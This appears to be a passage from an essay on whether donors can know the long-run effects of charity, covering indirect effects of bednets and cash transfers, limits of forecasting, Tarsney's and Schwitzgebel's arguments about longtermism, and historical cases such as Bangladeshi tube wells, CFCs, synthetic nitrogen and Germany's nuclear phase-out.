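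Measuring an effect in this way requires a comparable group that the effect has not reached, or has reached less. Researchers can find such groups for changes in births, deaths and incomes over a few decades, if they can keep track of the people involved. No such group exists for effects on the world's population in 2300 or on the chance of a global catastrophe, because everyone shares the same history. The effects that matter most to an impartial altruist may spread too widely for an experiment to detect, in which case the altruist has to rely on general arguments and whatever forecasting can add.

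### Animals and public services

Bednets may also affect animals. A child who survives will probably eat meat, fish or eggs for decades, and if many of the animals that supply this food live badly, that is a reason to think saving the child also does serious harm. If her parents later have fewer children, the effect is smaller but may not disappear, because she is alive before the forgone birth would have happened. Higher incomes may also lead families to eat more meat. Researchers can count the animals people eat, but they cannot infer from that count how much the animals suffer, or how to compare their suffering with the loss of a child's life.

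The effect on wild animals is even harder to assess. More people may need more farmland, leaving less habitat and so fewer wild animals. That would be bad if most wild animals have lives worth living, and good if most of them suffer more than they flourish. This effect is very unlikely to cancel the effect on farmed animals exactly, so anyone who gives animals much weight has to compare two large effects with little idea of the size of either.

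Charity may also have harmful political effects. Clough (2015), in *Effective altruism's political blind spot*, argued that charities working alongside public services may weaken democratic accountability and lead to worse services for the poorest people. As Greaves describes the worry, if outsiders fund health care, a government may do less to provide good care and its citizens may do less to demand it. If this happened on a large scale, a charity could save the children it reached while making things worse for many others.

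Clough's complaint that randomised trials tend to overlook such effects is partly right. Suppose a health ministry cuts its budget across the whole country because charities are handing out nets. Villages with and without nets lose the same services, so comparing them shows no loss. A trial can detect local changes, however. Egger and colleagues surveyed local public goods as part of their experiment and, apart from the slight rise in inequality, judged the effects on neighbours through public goods and other outside influences to be positive or nil. This is mildly reassuring about village life after a one-off payment, but it provides little evidence about how a national government responds to years of foreign funding for health.

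There are also reasons to expect the opposite effect. If fewer children have malaria, clinics have more time for other patients, and families who are less often ill may be better able to press officials for improvements. Which tendency is stronger probably depends on the government. Donated nets can displace a health ministry's spending only if the ministry would have bought nets itself, and it may then spend the money on something better. With enough records of health budgets, one might estimate this for a particular country over ten or twenty years, but the lasting effect on its political institutions would be much harder to estimate.

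### What charity evaluators count

Charity evaluators analyse only some indirect effects. GiveWell (2018) explained that its models focus on the outcomes it expects to account for most of a programme's effect on welfare. For this reason, it had analysed how cash transfers affect non-recipients' spending, giving most weight to studies of programmes similar to GiveDirectly's.

Its later analysis shows how much this can matter. In GiveWell's *GiveDirectly's Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024), the estimate for a $1 million donation in Rwanda looks like this, with one unit equal to doubling one person's consumption for a year:

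| Benefit | Units of value | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Higher consumption for recipients | 5,736 | 52% |
| Higher consumption for non-recipients | 3,630 | 33% |
| Deaths prevented | 837 | 8% |
| Other benefits and downsides | 818 | 7% |

Benefits to people who receive no money make up a third of the total. If GiveWell had taken the Kenyan results at face value, it would have put those benefits at about 180 per cent of recipients' own gains. It settled on 60 to 70 per cent because the estimates were imprecise, the researchers could not observe trade with other areas, earlier studies had found smaller effects, and the effect was larger than it had expected. It also halved the measured effect on child deaths. GiveWell calls its adjustments to the effects on non-recipients speculative, and its range for those effects in Rwanda is 338 to 5,673 units.

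So evaluators need judgement even for an effect that researchers have measured in a large experiment. But the disagreement is about the effect's size, since GiveWell thinks the effect on non-recipients is probably positive. GiveWell's model counts recipients' higher consumption for ten years, a period that follow-up surveys can cover.

Counting an indirect effect for one charity but not for another can distort the comparison between them. GiveWell acknowledges this and has left open whether health programmes that raise incomes should also be credited with benefits to neighbours. GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Research Strategy"* refers to other checks, including whether its recommended charities save the same people's lives each year and whether its funding crowds out other money. These checks make the near-term estimates more reliable, but they can't establish that the effects outside the model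 cancel out. A donor who relies on GiveWell's ranking to do the most good overall has to assume something like this.

### The dispute over further effects

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, thought there was a general reason to expect the further effects of helping people to be good. In GiveWell's *Flow-through effects* (2013), he pointed out that quality of life has improved in nearly every measurable way since the Industrial Revolution, and that people in rich countries live longer, report more happiness and have more secure rights. He added that many fears about new technology had not come true. As people become healthier and wealthier, they can work on problems they previously had to ignore, so the benefits of a donation might spread well beyond the people it directly helps. He allowed that humanity might have been safer from global catastrophes with no economic development at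 all, but thought that faster development now seemed safer than slower. He also said he had done less empirical research on the question than he would have liked.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, thought it was an open question whether charity's indirect effects are good or bad overall. The history that Karnofsky cites is a good reason to expect further benefits for people over the next few decades. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because a technology that improves life for two centuries could still cause a catastrophe after that. It also covers only human welfare, and over the same period growing wealth and better technology made it possible to raise animals on an industrial scale.

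The philosophers Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead broadly agreed that indirect effects matter, but raised other problems in the comments. Ord pointed out that a correlation between wealth and welfare does not show that wealth causes welfare. Even if it does, he said, the further effects of a donation might be tiny compared with its direct benefit. He added that aid had a much better record of improving health than of increasing growth. Karnofsky thought the record on growth was inconclusive, because aid tends to go to countries where growth faces more obstacles.

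Beckstead questioned whether indirect effects should change which problem a donor works on. Karnofsky replied with an example in which a donor has a 10 per cent chance of solving problem X, which would save 1,000 lives, or a 0.1 per cent chance of solving problem Y, which would save a million. Counting only direct effects, working on Y is ten times better, because it saves 1,000 lives in expectation and working on X saves 100. But if each person saved has a 1 per cent chance of working on whichever problem remains, with the same odds of success, then solving X would produce about ten people who try to solve Y, and their combined chance of solving it would be about 1 per cent.

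Karnofsky concluded that working on X becomes about ten times better than working on Y, but his own figures don't support this. The 1 per cent chance of solving Y arises only if the donor first solves X, so the expected total for X is 0.1 × (1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000) = 1,100 lives. The total for Y, including the people who would go on to solve X, is about 1,001. Indirect effects do reverse the ranking, but they make X only about 10 per cent better than Y.

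Beckstead objected that the example depends on there being only two problems, one of them enormous. In a world with many problems, he expected indirect benefits to be roughly proportional to direct ones, though he later accepted that the example might apply to a few all-or-nothing, world-changing projects. Proportionality would let donors rank charities by their direct effects alone, but only if the indirect effects are good. If they are harmful and larger than the direct benefits, the charity that saves the most lives may also do the most harm.

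### Everyday choices

Greaves thinks this uncertainty changes how people behave. Some who would otherwise give a large part of their income to charity give nothing, because they want more confidence that the money would do good. Others give less than they would without these doubts. These reactions are understandable, but not donating also has unknown effects, because whatever the donor buys instead will affect people, economies and animals too.

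She then questions her own account. A government deciding whether to go to war, or to raise taxes to pay for schools, has serious reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. So does someone choosing a degree course or a job, or deciding whether to have children. Even deciding whether to give up caffeine can meet the three conditions. Yet most people make such choices without feeling paralysed. Greaves suggests that being unable to decide whenever the arguments are inconclusive would be close to a mental illness.

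If the three conditions are what makes a donor clueless, people should feel just as clueless about these everyday choices. Greaves sees two possible explanations for why they don't. Perhaps donors who are deeply troubled by the arbitrariness of their choice are overreacting, and should use their judgement as they would when choosing a job. Or perhaps something other than the three conditions is troubling them.

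Donors feel worse about their uncertainty than other people do, perhaps partly because they want something different from their choices. Someone who takes a job because she likes the work has a reason to be content with it even if she never learns how it affected the rest of the world. A donor who gives up money solely to do the most good has no such reason. This difference would not show that donors are more uncertain than anyone else. A finance minister who is untroubled after raising taxes may know no more about the long-run effects of that decision than a worried donor knows about the effects of a donation.

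## How far ahead social and technological change can be predicted

No experiment can measure what a donation does to the world in 2300, so a donor who wants to know has to predict it. Better data and more practice might remove some of the obstacles to such predictions, but two well-known arguments suggest that others would remain however skilled forecasters became.

### Limits of principle

Karl Popper gave one of these arguments in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book directed against theories that claim to have found laws of historical development. It runs roughly as follows:

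1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second step rests on logic. If someone could state today exactly what physicists will discover in 2100, they would already know it, so it would no longer be a future discovery.

Popper's argument applies to the content of a discovery, but people can often predict that someone will make a discovery without knowing its content. An engineer may have good reason to expect cheaper batteries in ten years, and may foresee some of the effects on transport, without knowing which chemistry will make them cheaper. Popper also accepted predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, as in economics. He ruled out only predictions of developments that new knowledge could influence. New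 knowledge could influence few of a donation's effects over the next two years, but probably most of its effects over several centuries.

The other argument concerns chaotic systems, in which a tiny difference in starting conditions grows exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Tarsney warns in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that human societies may behave like this in the respects that determine the long-term effects of our acts. If so, nobody could measure the present precisely enough to influence the far future predictably.

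Averages can stay predictable even when chaos makes details unpredictable. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Oslo on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion* argues against longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. It complains that longtermists praise science for forecasting the climate eighty years ahead, yet cite failures like *The Population Bomb* to show that people can't make even basic short-term predictions. These positions conflict less than the essay suggests, because climate scientists use well-understood physics to predict averages for a given level of emissions, while *The Population Bomb* predicted famines, which depended partly on what plant breeders would achieve.

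### Tests of forecasting skill

Neither argument establishes how far ahead prediction is possible, so that question has to be studied by experiment. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) built an artificial music market to find out why hits are so hard to predict. More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors couldn't see what others had downloaded. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

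All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, but different songs became hits. Songs that did best among visitors choosing alone rarely did badly in the eight worlds, and songs that did worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Even a perfect judge of music could not have picked the hits, because they depended on which songs happened to get early downloads. Choosing free songs is very different from choosing a government or a career, but we can't repeat those choices in eight worlds to see whether their outcomes would vary as much.

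Salganik also helped to lead the Fragile Families Challenge (2020), which tested how well individual lives can be predicted. Researchers had followed more than 4,000 American families from a child's birth. The organizers gave 160 teams thousands of facts about each child's family, up to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at fifteen, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. The best models explained only about a fifth of the variation in grades and hardship, and about a twentieth in the other outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. We can't tell from this result whether the data lacked something important or the outcomes depended on chance events after age nine.

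Predictions about whole countries sometimes do better over much longer periods. In 2015, Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, wrote that there was no evidence anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from obvious predictions and occasional lucky guesses. Tarsney thought this too pessimistic because accuracy in Tetlock's own data fell towards chance but stayed significantly above it.

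Later results support Tarsney. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also considered 40 possible secessions and border changes.

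The researchers used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The average scores over all three periods were:

| Forecaster | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the topic | 0.034 | 0.097 |
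| Other forecasters | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Someone who gave every case the overall frequency | about 0.077 | 0.128 |

Experts on nuclear weapons did clearly better than non-experts, without predicting proliferation more often. When they put the chance of a country acquiring nuclear weapons above 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for non-experts. Experts on borders had no advantage, and errors about borders grew about 2.5 times as fast with time as errors about nuclear weapons.

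Tetlock and colleagues found that some people can predict some political changes 25 years ahead. But they deliberately chose things that change slowly and have known causes, in what they call a placid period of history. The samples were small, and 65 per cent of all the answers were zero.

Their forecasts of nuclear war are the most worrying for anyone interested in the long run. In 1997 the experts on nuclear weapons gave an average chance of 11 per cent that someone would use one in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18 per cent. No one did, so the experts scored better. If a war had broken out in the first ten years, they would have scored worse. A good record on ordinary events is therefore little help in judging who is right about rare catastrophes, which may matter more to the distant future than all ordinary events combined. For the next hundred years, the two groups gave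 similar chances, 40 and 42 per cent.

Technology can also change faster than good forecasters expect. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave it about 9 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. One such surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 2 per cent chance do sometimes happen, but when the institute checked the forecasts in 2025, it found that both groups had also underestimated progress on other AI tests.

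### Predicting the difference an act makes

Most of these forecasts are about what will happen. *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a research proposal, calls them "state" forecasts and contrasts them with "impact" forecasts, which are about the difference an action makes. People who want to improve the world need impact forecasts.

Someone can be good at predicting what will happen but bad at predicting how an action would change it, or the reverse. A demographer might predict a country's population in 2050 fairly accurately without knowing whether bednets will raise or lower it. A doctor may have no idea whether a patient will live to ninety but know that giving up smoking would improve her chances. So people may still know how to help poor children despite the failed predictions in the Fragile Families Challenge. Nor does success in predicting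 national borders show that anyone knows which border changes would do good.

Researchers have started to test impact forecasts by asking people to predict the results of randomised trials. In one study, 511 people made 25,980 forecasts about seven trials, each of which had measured an effect lasting at least five years. Experienced forecasters and academics did better than lay people. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) looked at 100 projects and found that people overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Specialists in a field were no more accurate than other academics, and more confident people tended to be less accurate.

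These results are encouraging for a donor who wants to know what a programme will do in five years. David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt have also written about forecasting the far future, and *Bridging Data and Humanity* reports that they see nonlinear dynamics and incomplete data as serious obstacles to it.

Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* attempts to put numbers on the problem. It uses trials in development economics to measure how the error in predicted effects grows over 1 to 20 years, and then extends the trend. The noisier a prediction becomes, the more weight one should give to what one believed before seeing it. In the simplest version, with a prior centred on zero, the revised estimate is

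revised estimate = predicted effect × P / (P + N),

where P is the variance of the prior and N is the variance of the prediction's error. When N is nine times P, only a tenth of the predicted effect is left. On the author's preferred figures, this happens after 561 years, and only a hundredth is left after 6,168 years.

The author calls these figures highly uncertain, as one would expect of a claim about 6,000 years based on 20 years of data. The choice of prior matters even more, because the estimate shrinks towards the prior, which here is zero. A donor who has conflicting reasons to expect good and bad long-run effects may not know what her prior should be, and more noise makes her rely on it more.

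In some cases, a long-run forecast hardly needs to be accurate. Millner and Heyen (2020), in *Prediction*, point out that short-run predictions can partly replace long-run ones if people can adjust their plans as they go. A finance ministry doesn't need to know next decade's tax receipts if it can change tax rates every year. But this works only for effects that someone can later detect and correct.

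When no one can correct an action's effects later, expected value reasoning only requires predicting them slightly better than chance, but that ability must be real. The visitor to Norcross's prison had such an ability and knew it, because the coins were fair. Someone who claims to predict the direction of long-run effects correctly 50.1 per cent of the time would need about a million independent forecasts to show that this wasn't luck. Past forecasts don't provide this evidence. As Open Philanthropy found, many long-range ones are too vague to score, and others concern quantities that people may have stopped measuring. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead.

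### How long an influence lasts

Tarsney asks whether effects on the far future could still dominate expected value if our influence fades. He considers acts that aim to put the world into some lasting state, such as one in which human civilisation survives the next thousand years. Such an act influences the future until some outside event makes it irrelevant whether the act succeeded. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the act had saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth and build a civilisation anyway.

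If humanity stays on Earth, the expected long-run value of the act is

EV = p × v × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt.

Here p is how much the act changes the probability that the world is in the desired state a thousand years from now, when t = 0. The value of a year in that state is v, and r is the expected number of wiping-out events per year. The term e^(−rt) is the chance that none has happened by time t, and T is when the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If T is much larger than 1/r, the result is very close to p × v / r.

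Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Spending it on public health in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on reducing the risk of human extinction would change p by a very small amount. He supposes that if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they could raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point. Since $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He sets v at 6 billion years of healthy life per year, roughly today's level. If r is one in a million, the expected value is

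2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ / 10⁻⁶ = 120 years of healthy life.

So public health has a much higher expected value, even though the influence lasts for a million years on average. But Tarsney deliberately chose low figures. If p were one in ten billion and the future were 100 times as valuable per year, reducing extinction risk would have the higher expected value whenever r was below about 0.6 per cent. Space settlement makes an even bigger difference, because the number of inhabited stars would grow with the cube of time. With the original p and r, the expected value then rises from 120 years of healthy life to about 470 billion.

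Even if we assign a probability of only one in a thousand to people settling space, and one in a thousand to r then being as low as one in a million, the expected value is at least 474,000. Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives the objection from fading influence if we are willing to maximise expected value, but he worries that it may survive only because of tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

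In the formula, fading and unknown sign are different problems because the rate r affects only the size of the result, while p can change its sign. Tarsney notes that p can be negative, but says an agent would choose such an act for its long-run effects only if she judged p to be positive. He also assumes that the main dispute isn't about harmful side effects.

That judgement may be the hard part. Research on dangerous viruses could help to prevent a pandemic, or start one if a sample escaped. Suppose a donor can't say whether p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ or −1 × 10⁻¹⁴. If humanity stays on Earth and r is one in a million, the expected long-run effect is between a loss of 60 years of healthy life and a gain of 120. An immediate benefit of 10,000 years would far exceed either figure, so it would decide the choice. If humanity settles space, the range runs from a loss of about 240 billion years to a gain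 of about 470 billion, and the immediate benefit is too small to matter.

### The washout argument

Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, argues that we cannot be justified in believing that anything we can do now will have a non-negligible good influence a billion or more years from now. He still supports many of the precautions longtermists recommend, because they are plausibly good for the next thousand years.

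In one version of his argument, if an act has any chance of producing infinitely many good and infinitely many bad effects, its expected value includes ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. This is a serious problem for expected value, but it has little to do with prediction, because it would affect a comparison between giving to charity and burning down a neighbour's house just as much as one between two careful plans for the far future.

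In another version, influence fades almost completely. For a donation to add a trillion happy lives in a billion years, a long chain of events has to hold, each depending on the one before. If the chain has a 50 per cent chance of breaking every century, the chance that it lasts a billion years is less than one in 10^1,000,000. Schwitzgebel also tries a more generous assumption, a 1 per cent chance of breaking every million years, but the chance of lasting a billion years is still only 0.004 per cent.

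Schwitzgebel had argued similarly in an earlier essay that humanity cannot last a million years if it faces a 1 per cent risk of destruction every century. *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022) finds this unpersuasive because it treats the risk as known. If the risk were certain to stay at 1 per cent, the chance of surviving that long would indeed be less than one in 10⁴³. But someone who is 99.9 per cent confident of this, and thinks there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the risk soon falls to almost nothing, should give humanity about a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving a million years. Tarsney makes the general point that when we are uncertain how often events occur that would wipe out our influence, each year without one is evidence that they are rare. Our influence therefore fades more slowly than any single estimate of their rate suggests.

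Schwitzgebel could answer that survival is not enough, because one person's donation has to make the difference. He thinks a thousand lucky steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, is an optimistic estimate of what this would take, which gives a probability of one in 10^1,000. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent. If getting through the next few centuries made most of the later steps likely, the probability would be vastly higher. When a reviewer assigned an equally tiny probability to Tarsney's optimistic assumptions about space settlement, Tarsney rejected it as overconfident, and the same criticism seems fair here. Nobody knows enough to call the donation's influence negligible, though this doesn't show that the influence is large.

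The argument is harder to answer when it concerns whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad overall. Schwitzgebel imagines a nuclear war that has a 5 per cent chance of destroying humanity, but would frighten any survivors into reducing the risk of extinction from 2 per cent per century to 1.9 per cent. Over 10,000 years, humanity's chance of survival would be 13.3 per cent without the war and 14.0 per cent with it. His point is that such stories are easy to make up and put numbers on, and that we have no good way to tell which are true.

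Schwitzgebel suggests that we might treat the good and bad possibilities as exactly balanced and so ignore them. But this requires the kind of symmetry that Greaves found in her stories about dictators. A story in which war teaches caution is not the mirror image of one in which war leads to lasting tyranny, and nothing makes them equally likely. He also suggests that expected value gives no useful answer this far ahead, in which case we need some other reason for leaving the distant future out of the decision.

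He allows one exception, obliterating the Earth, which he thinks we could reasonably expect to make the next billion years go much worse. He adds that even this is open to doubt, because future lives might be so miserable that it would be better if they never began.

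## Interventions whose later effects changed the verdict on them

Some large projects of the twentieth century are old enough that we can compare their expected effects with what happened. In four well-known cases, tube wells in Bangladesh, chlorofluorocarbons, synthetic nitrogen and the movement against nuclear power, later effects changed the verdict or at least put it in doubt. These effects all occurred within about a century, so the cases test only the nearest part of the long run.

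### Tube wells in Bangladesh

In the 1970s, many people in rural Bangladesh drank surface water full of germs, and diarrhoea killed up to 36 of every 1,000 infants. The government and UNICEF responded with tube wells, narrow pipes that bring up groundwater. By the early 1990s, according to *When Water Quality Crises Drive Change*, rural areas had about 2.5 million of them, serving 95 per cent of the population.

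Much of the shallow groundwater contained arsenic, which causes skin lesions and, after years of exposure, cancer. Officials recognised the problem in 1993, after similar discoveries in neighbouring West Bengal. *Columbia Program Digs Deeper into Arsenic Dilemma* cites a 2001 survey which estimated that 35 million people were exposed to water above the national limit of 50 micrograms per litre, and 57 million to water above the World Health Organization's limit of 10.

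The planners thought of unsafe water as water with germs in it, and standard tests at the time did not include arsenic. They could have tested for it, since doctors in Taiwan had linked arsenic in well water to skin cancer by the 1960s. But nobody had much reason to suspect Bangladesh in particular until the cases in West Bengal came to light in the 1980s, and it is harder to excuse drilling more untested wells after that.

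The wells undoubtedly caused mass exposure to arsenic, but whether they did more harm than good is disputed. Infant deaths from diarrhoea fell to 13 per 1,000. *Increase in Diarrheal Disease Associated with Arsenic Mitigation in Bangladesh* attributes the fall to several causes, especially oral rehydration salts, and disputes the common assumption that it was due to the wells. *Diarrheal disease risk in rural Bangladesh decreases as tubewell density increases* found less cholera and dysentery where wells were denser, though the study was observational. With roughly three million births a year, the fall amounts to about 70,000 fewer infant deaths annually. If the wells account for a quarter of it, they save about 17,000 infants a year, and arsenic would have to do a comparable amount of harm for the wells to be harmful overall.

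The verdict on the wells also depends on what they are compared with. *Risky Trade-offs* (Mead 2004) describes a study led by the epidemiologist Kamalini Lokuge, which suggested that moving people away from their wells would eventually reduce disease but might first cause a considerable rise in diarrhoea. So the wells were quite possibly better than pond water, but they were clearly worse than they would have been if each had been tested for arsenic and drilled deeper where the test failed.

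### Chlorofluorocarbons

Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. In 1928, the engineer Thomas Midgley and his colleagues identified chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a substitute that doesn't catch fire or poison people. Midgley demonstrated this in 1930 by inhaling the gas and blowing out a candle with it. Manufacturers later used CFCs in aerosol cans and foams as well.

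CFCs are safe indoors because they hardly react with anything. That stability also lets them survive for decades in the open air and drift up to the stratosphere. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that ultraviolet light would break CFCs apart there and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules because it is freed after each round of the reaction. Less ozone means that more of the radiation that causes skin cancer reaches the ground. In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Two years later, governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which led to the end of almost all CFC production.

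Midgley could hardly have foreseen this. The first chemical theory of the ozone layer appeared only in 1930, and nobody measured CFCs in the open air until the early 1970s. He could have asked where such a durable gas would end up, but no one could have told him why it mattered. Luck also limited the damage. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If industry had used bromine instead of chlorine in its refrigerants, severe ozone loss might have occurred before anyone understood the chemistry.

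The ozone loss from CFCs is well established, but keeping the old refrigerants might not have been better. They would have caused more poisonings and perhaps slowed progress in keeping food fresh. In hindsight, it would have been better to keep CFCs out of spray cans and develop other safe refrigerants sooner.

### Synthetic nitrogen

Crops and explosives manufacturers both need nitrogen in a reactive form such as ammonia. In October 1908, Fritz Haber filed his patent for making ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and Smil (1999) dates the start of commercial production to 9 September 1913. Erisman and colleagues (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, note that Haber wanted to supply both farms and munitions factories, although he mentioned only food in his Nobel lecture.

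Judged only by its effects up to 1918, synthetic ammonia would look harmful. It kept Germany's guns supplied after the Allied blockade cut the country off from Chilean nitrate, and Erisman and colleagues think this prevented what might have been a swift Allied victory. But synthetic ammonia was also used to make fertiliser. They estimate that nitrogen fertiliser fed 48 per cent of the world's population in 2008 and supported about four billion births over the century. Smil's earlier estimate was almost two-fifths of the population.

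Counting further effects makes the verdict less clear again. In 2005, farmers used about 100 million tonnes of this nitrogen, but people ate only 17 million tonnes of it. Much of the rest ends up in rivers, coastal waters and the air, where it feeds algal blooms and reduces the variety of wild species. The extra billions of people also affect animals and later generations, and whether those effects are good or bad overall is as uncertain as it is for bednets. Erisman and colleagues say it is "questionable" how far the consequences have been beneficial on balance. More data would help in assessing the pollution, but it can't settle how much an additional life is worth.

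Erisman and colleagues also link synthetic nitrogen to 100 to 150 million deaths in armed conflicts. This figure is better read as the number of people who died in wars where synthetic nitrogen was used than as the number it killed, since armies had other sources of nitrate and other weapons.

Erisman and colleagues say Haber could not foresee the pollution. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) argues that manure and legumes could not have replaced synthetic fertilizer. This compares our world with one in which nobody ever learned to make ammonia cheaply. But other chemists were working on the problem, so if Haber had failed, someone else would probably have succeeded later. His work may mainly have made the discovery happen sooner, which would have made little difference to the population in 2008 but possibly a great deal of difference to the First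 World War.

### Opposition to nuclear power

The movement against nuclear power grew in the 1970s out of fears about accidents, radioactive waste and weapons. Its critics say it led to deaths, because utilities burned coal instead and coal smoke is deadly.

*Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) gives the best-known estimate, that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. It uses European estimates of about 29 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal, 3 from gas and 0.07 from nuclear power, and assumes that coal would have replaced about 95 per cent of the world's nuclear electricity. The estimate for coal could be four times too high or too low, and if gas had replaced the reactors, the total would be about a tenth as large. Critics accused Kharecha and Hansen of picking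 the worst figures for coal, which the two researchers denied in a published reply.

The 1.84 million figure is based on the reactors that ran, not those that opponents stopped, so it doesn't measure the harm done by opposing nuclear power, though people sometimes cite it that way. Nobody knows how many more reactors would have been built without the protests, because high costs also ended many plans.

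After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut almost half of its reactors at once. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. They put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70 per cent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes their estimate of 1,100 deaths a year. The version published in 2022 lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion, but still concluded that only someone who greatly overestimated the risk or cost of an accident could think the benefits were greater.

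In this case the missed link was knowable, because the coal plants already existed and their smoke was known to kill people. Yet the public debate compared reactors with a safe alternative rather than with coal. The obvious alternative was to run the existing reactors for longer and close coal plants first. Even so, emLab's *Out of phase* reports that 81 per cent of Germans supported the phase-out in 2015.

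The verdict on the anti-nuclear movement as a whole is less certain. Kharecha and Hansen leave out the spread of nuclear weapons because the uncertainties are too large. If a nuclear war would kill a billion people, and opposition to reactors lowered the chance of one by 0.2 percentage points, that opposition saved two million lives in expectation, more than Kharecha and Hansen credit to all the world's reactors. The movement also helped create the German Green party, which in government supported the solar subsidies that helped make panels cheap everywhere. Both effects are hard to estimate, and each could matter more than the deaths in Germany.

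### Merton's causes of unanticipated consequences

The sociologist Robert Merton asked why people fail to foresee the results of what they do in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). He gave five causes:

- Ignorance, including ignorance that would take too much time or effort to remedy.
- Error, such as assuming that what worked before will work again.
- The "imperious immediacy of interest", when people want the immediate result so badly that they don't consider any other.
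- Basic values, when people feel bound to act in a certain way and so do not ask what will follow.
- Self-defeating prediction, when a public forecast changes what people do and so fails to come true.

CFCs and fertiliser pollution are both close to pure cases of ignorance. The wells combine error with immediacy, since engineers trying to stop infants dying applied a test of clean water that had worked well elsewhere. Germany's phase-out looks like error, although basic values also played a part for those who thought nuclear power wrong whatever replaced it. Haber's explosives don't belong on Merton's list, because he foresaw and wanted them. The ozone case also includes a self-defeating prediction, since the worst forecasts failed to come true partly because governments believed them.

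The errors with wells and reactors were mostly foreseeable, while the effects of CFCs were mostly unpredictable. More careful checking can reduce foreseeable errors, but it helps with unpredictable effects only if someone knows what to check for. The two are also easier to tell apart in hindsight. Testing for arsenic seems obvious now, but in 1975 arsenic was one of many substances that might have been in the water, and testing for all of them would have delayed the wells while children died.

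### What a list of reversals proves

These four cases are famous because the verdict on them changed or came into dispute. Iodised salt rarely appears in such lists, because nobody has found a later effect that makes it look worse. A hundred reversals would be alarming among two hundred projects but unremarkable among a hundred thousand. People who compile these lists seldom say how many projects they started from, so the lists don't show how common reversals are. The same is true of lists of reversals in thinking about how to do good, and of lists of AI safety efforts said to have backfired.

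Lists of reversals are also biased in the opposite direction, because a reversal is included only if someone notices the later effect and traces it to its cause. Arsenic leaves marks on the skin, and instruments can measure ozone. If a policy slightly weakened a country's institutions over two centuries, probably nobody would ever trace the damage to the policy. These examples show that a project with a strong near-term case can do great unforeseen harm, but we can't infer from them how often this happens.

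Medicine comes closest to having an estimate of the share of interventions whose verdict later changed. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in one leading journal and counted how often an established practice proved no better than a lesser treatment. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) made a similar count on a larger scale, excluding results that a later review of the evidence contradicted. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covers cancer treatment.

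| Study | Tests of established practices | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

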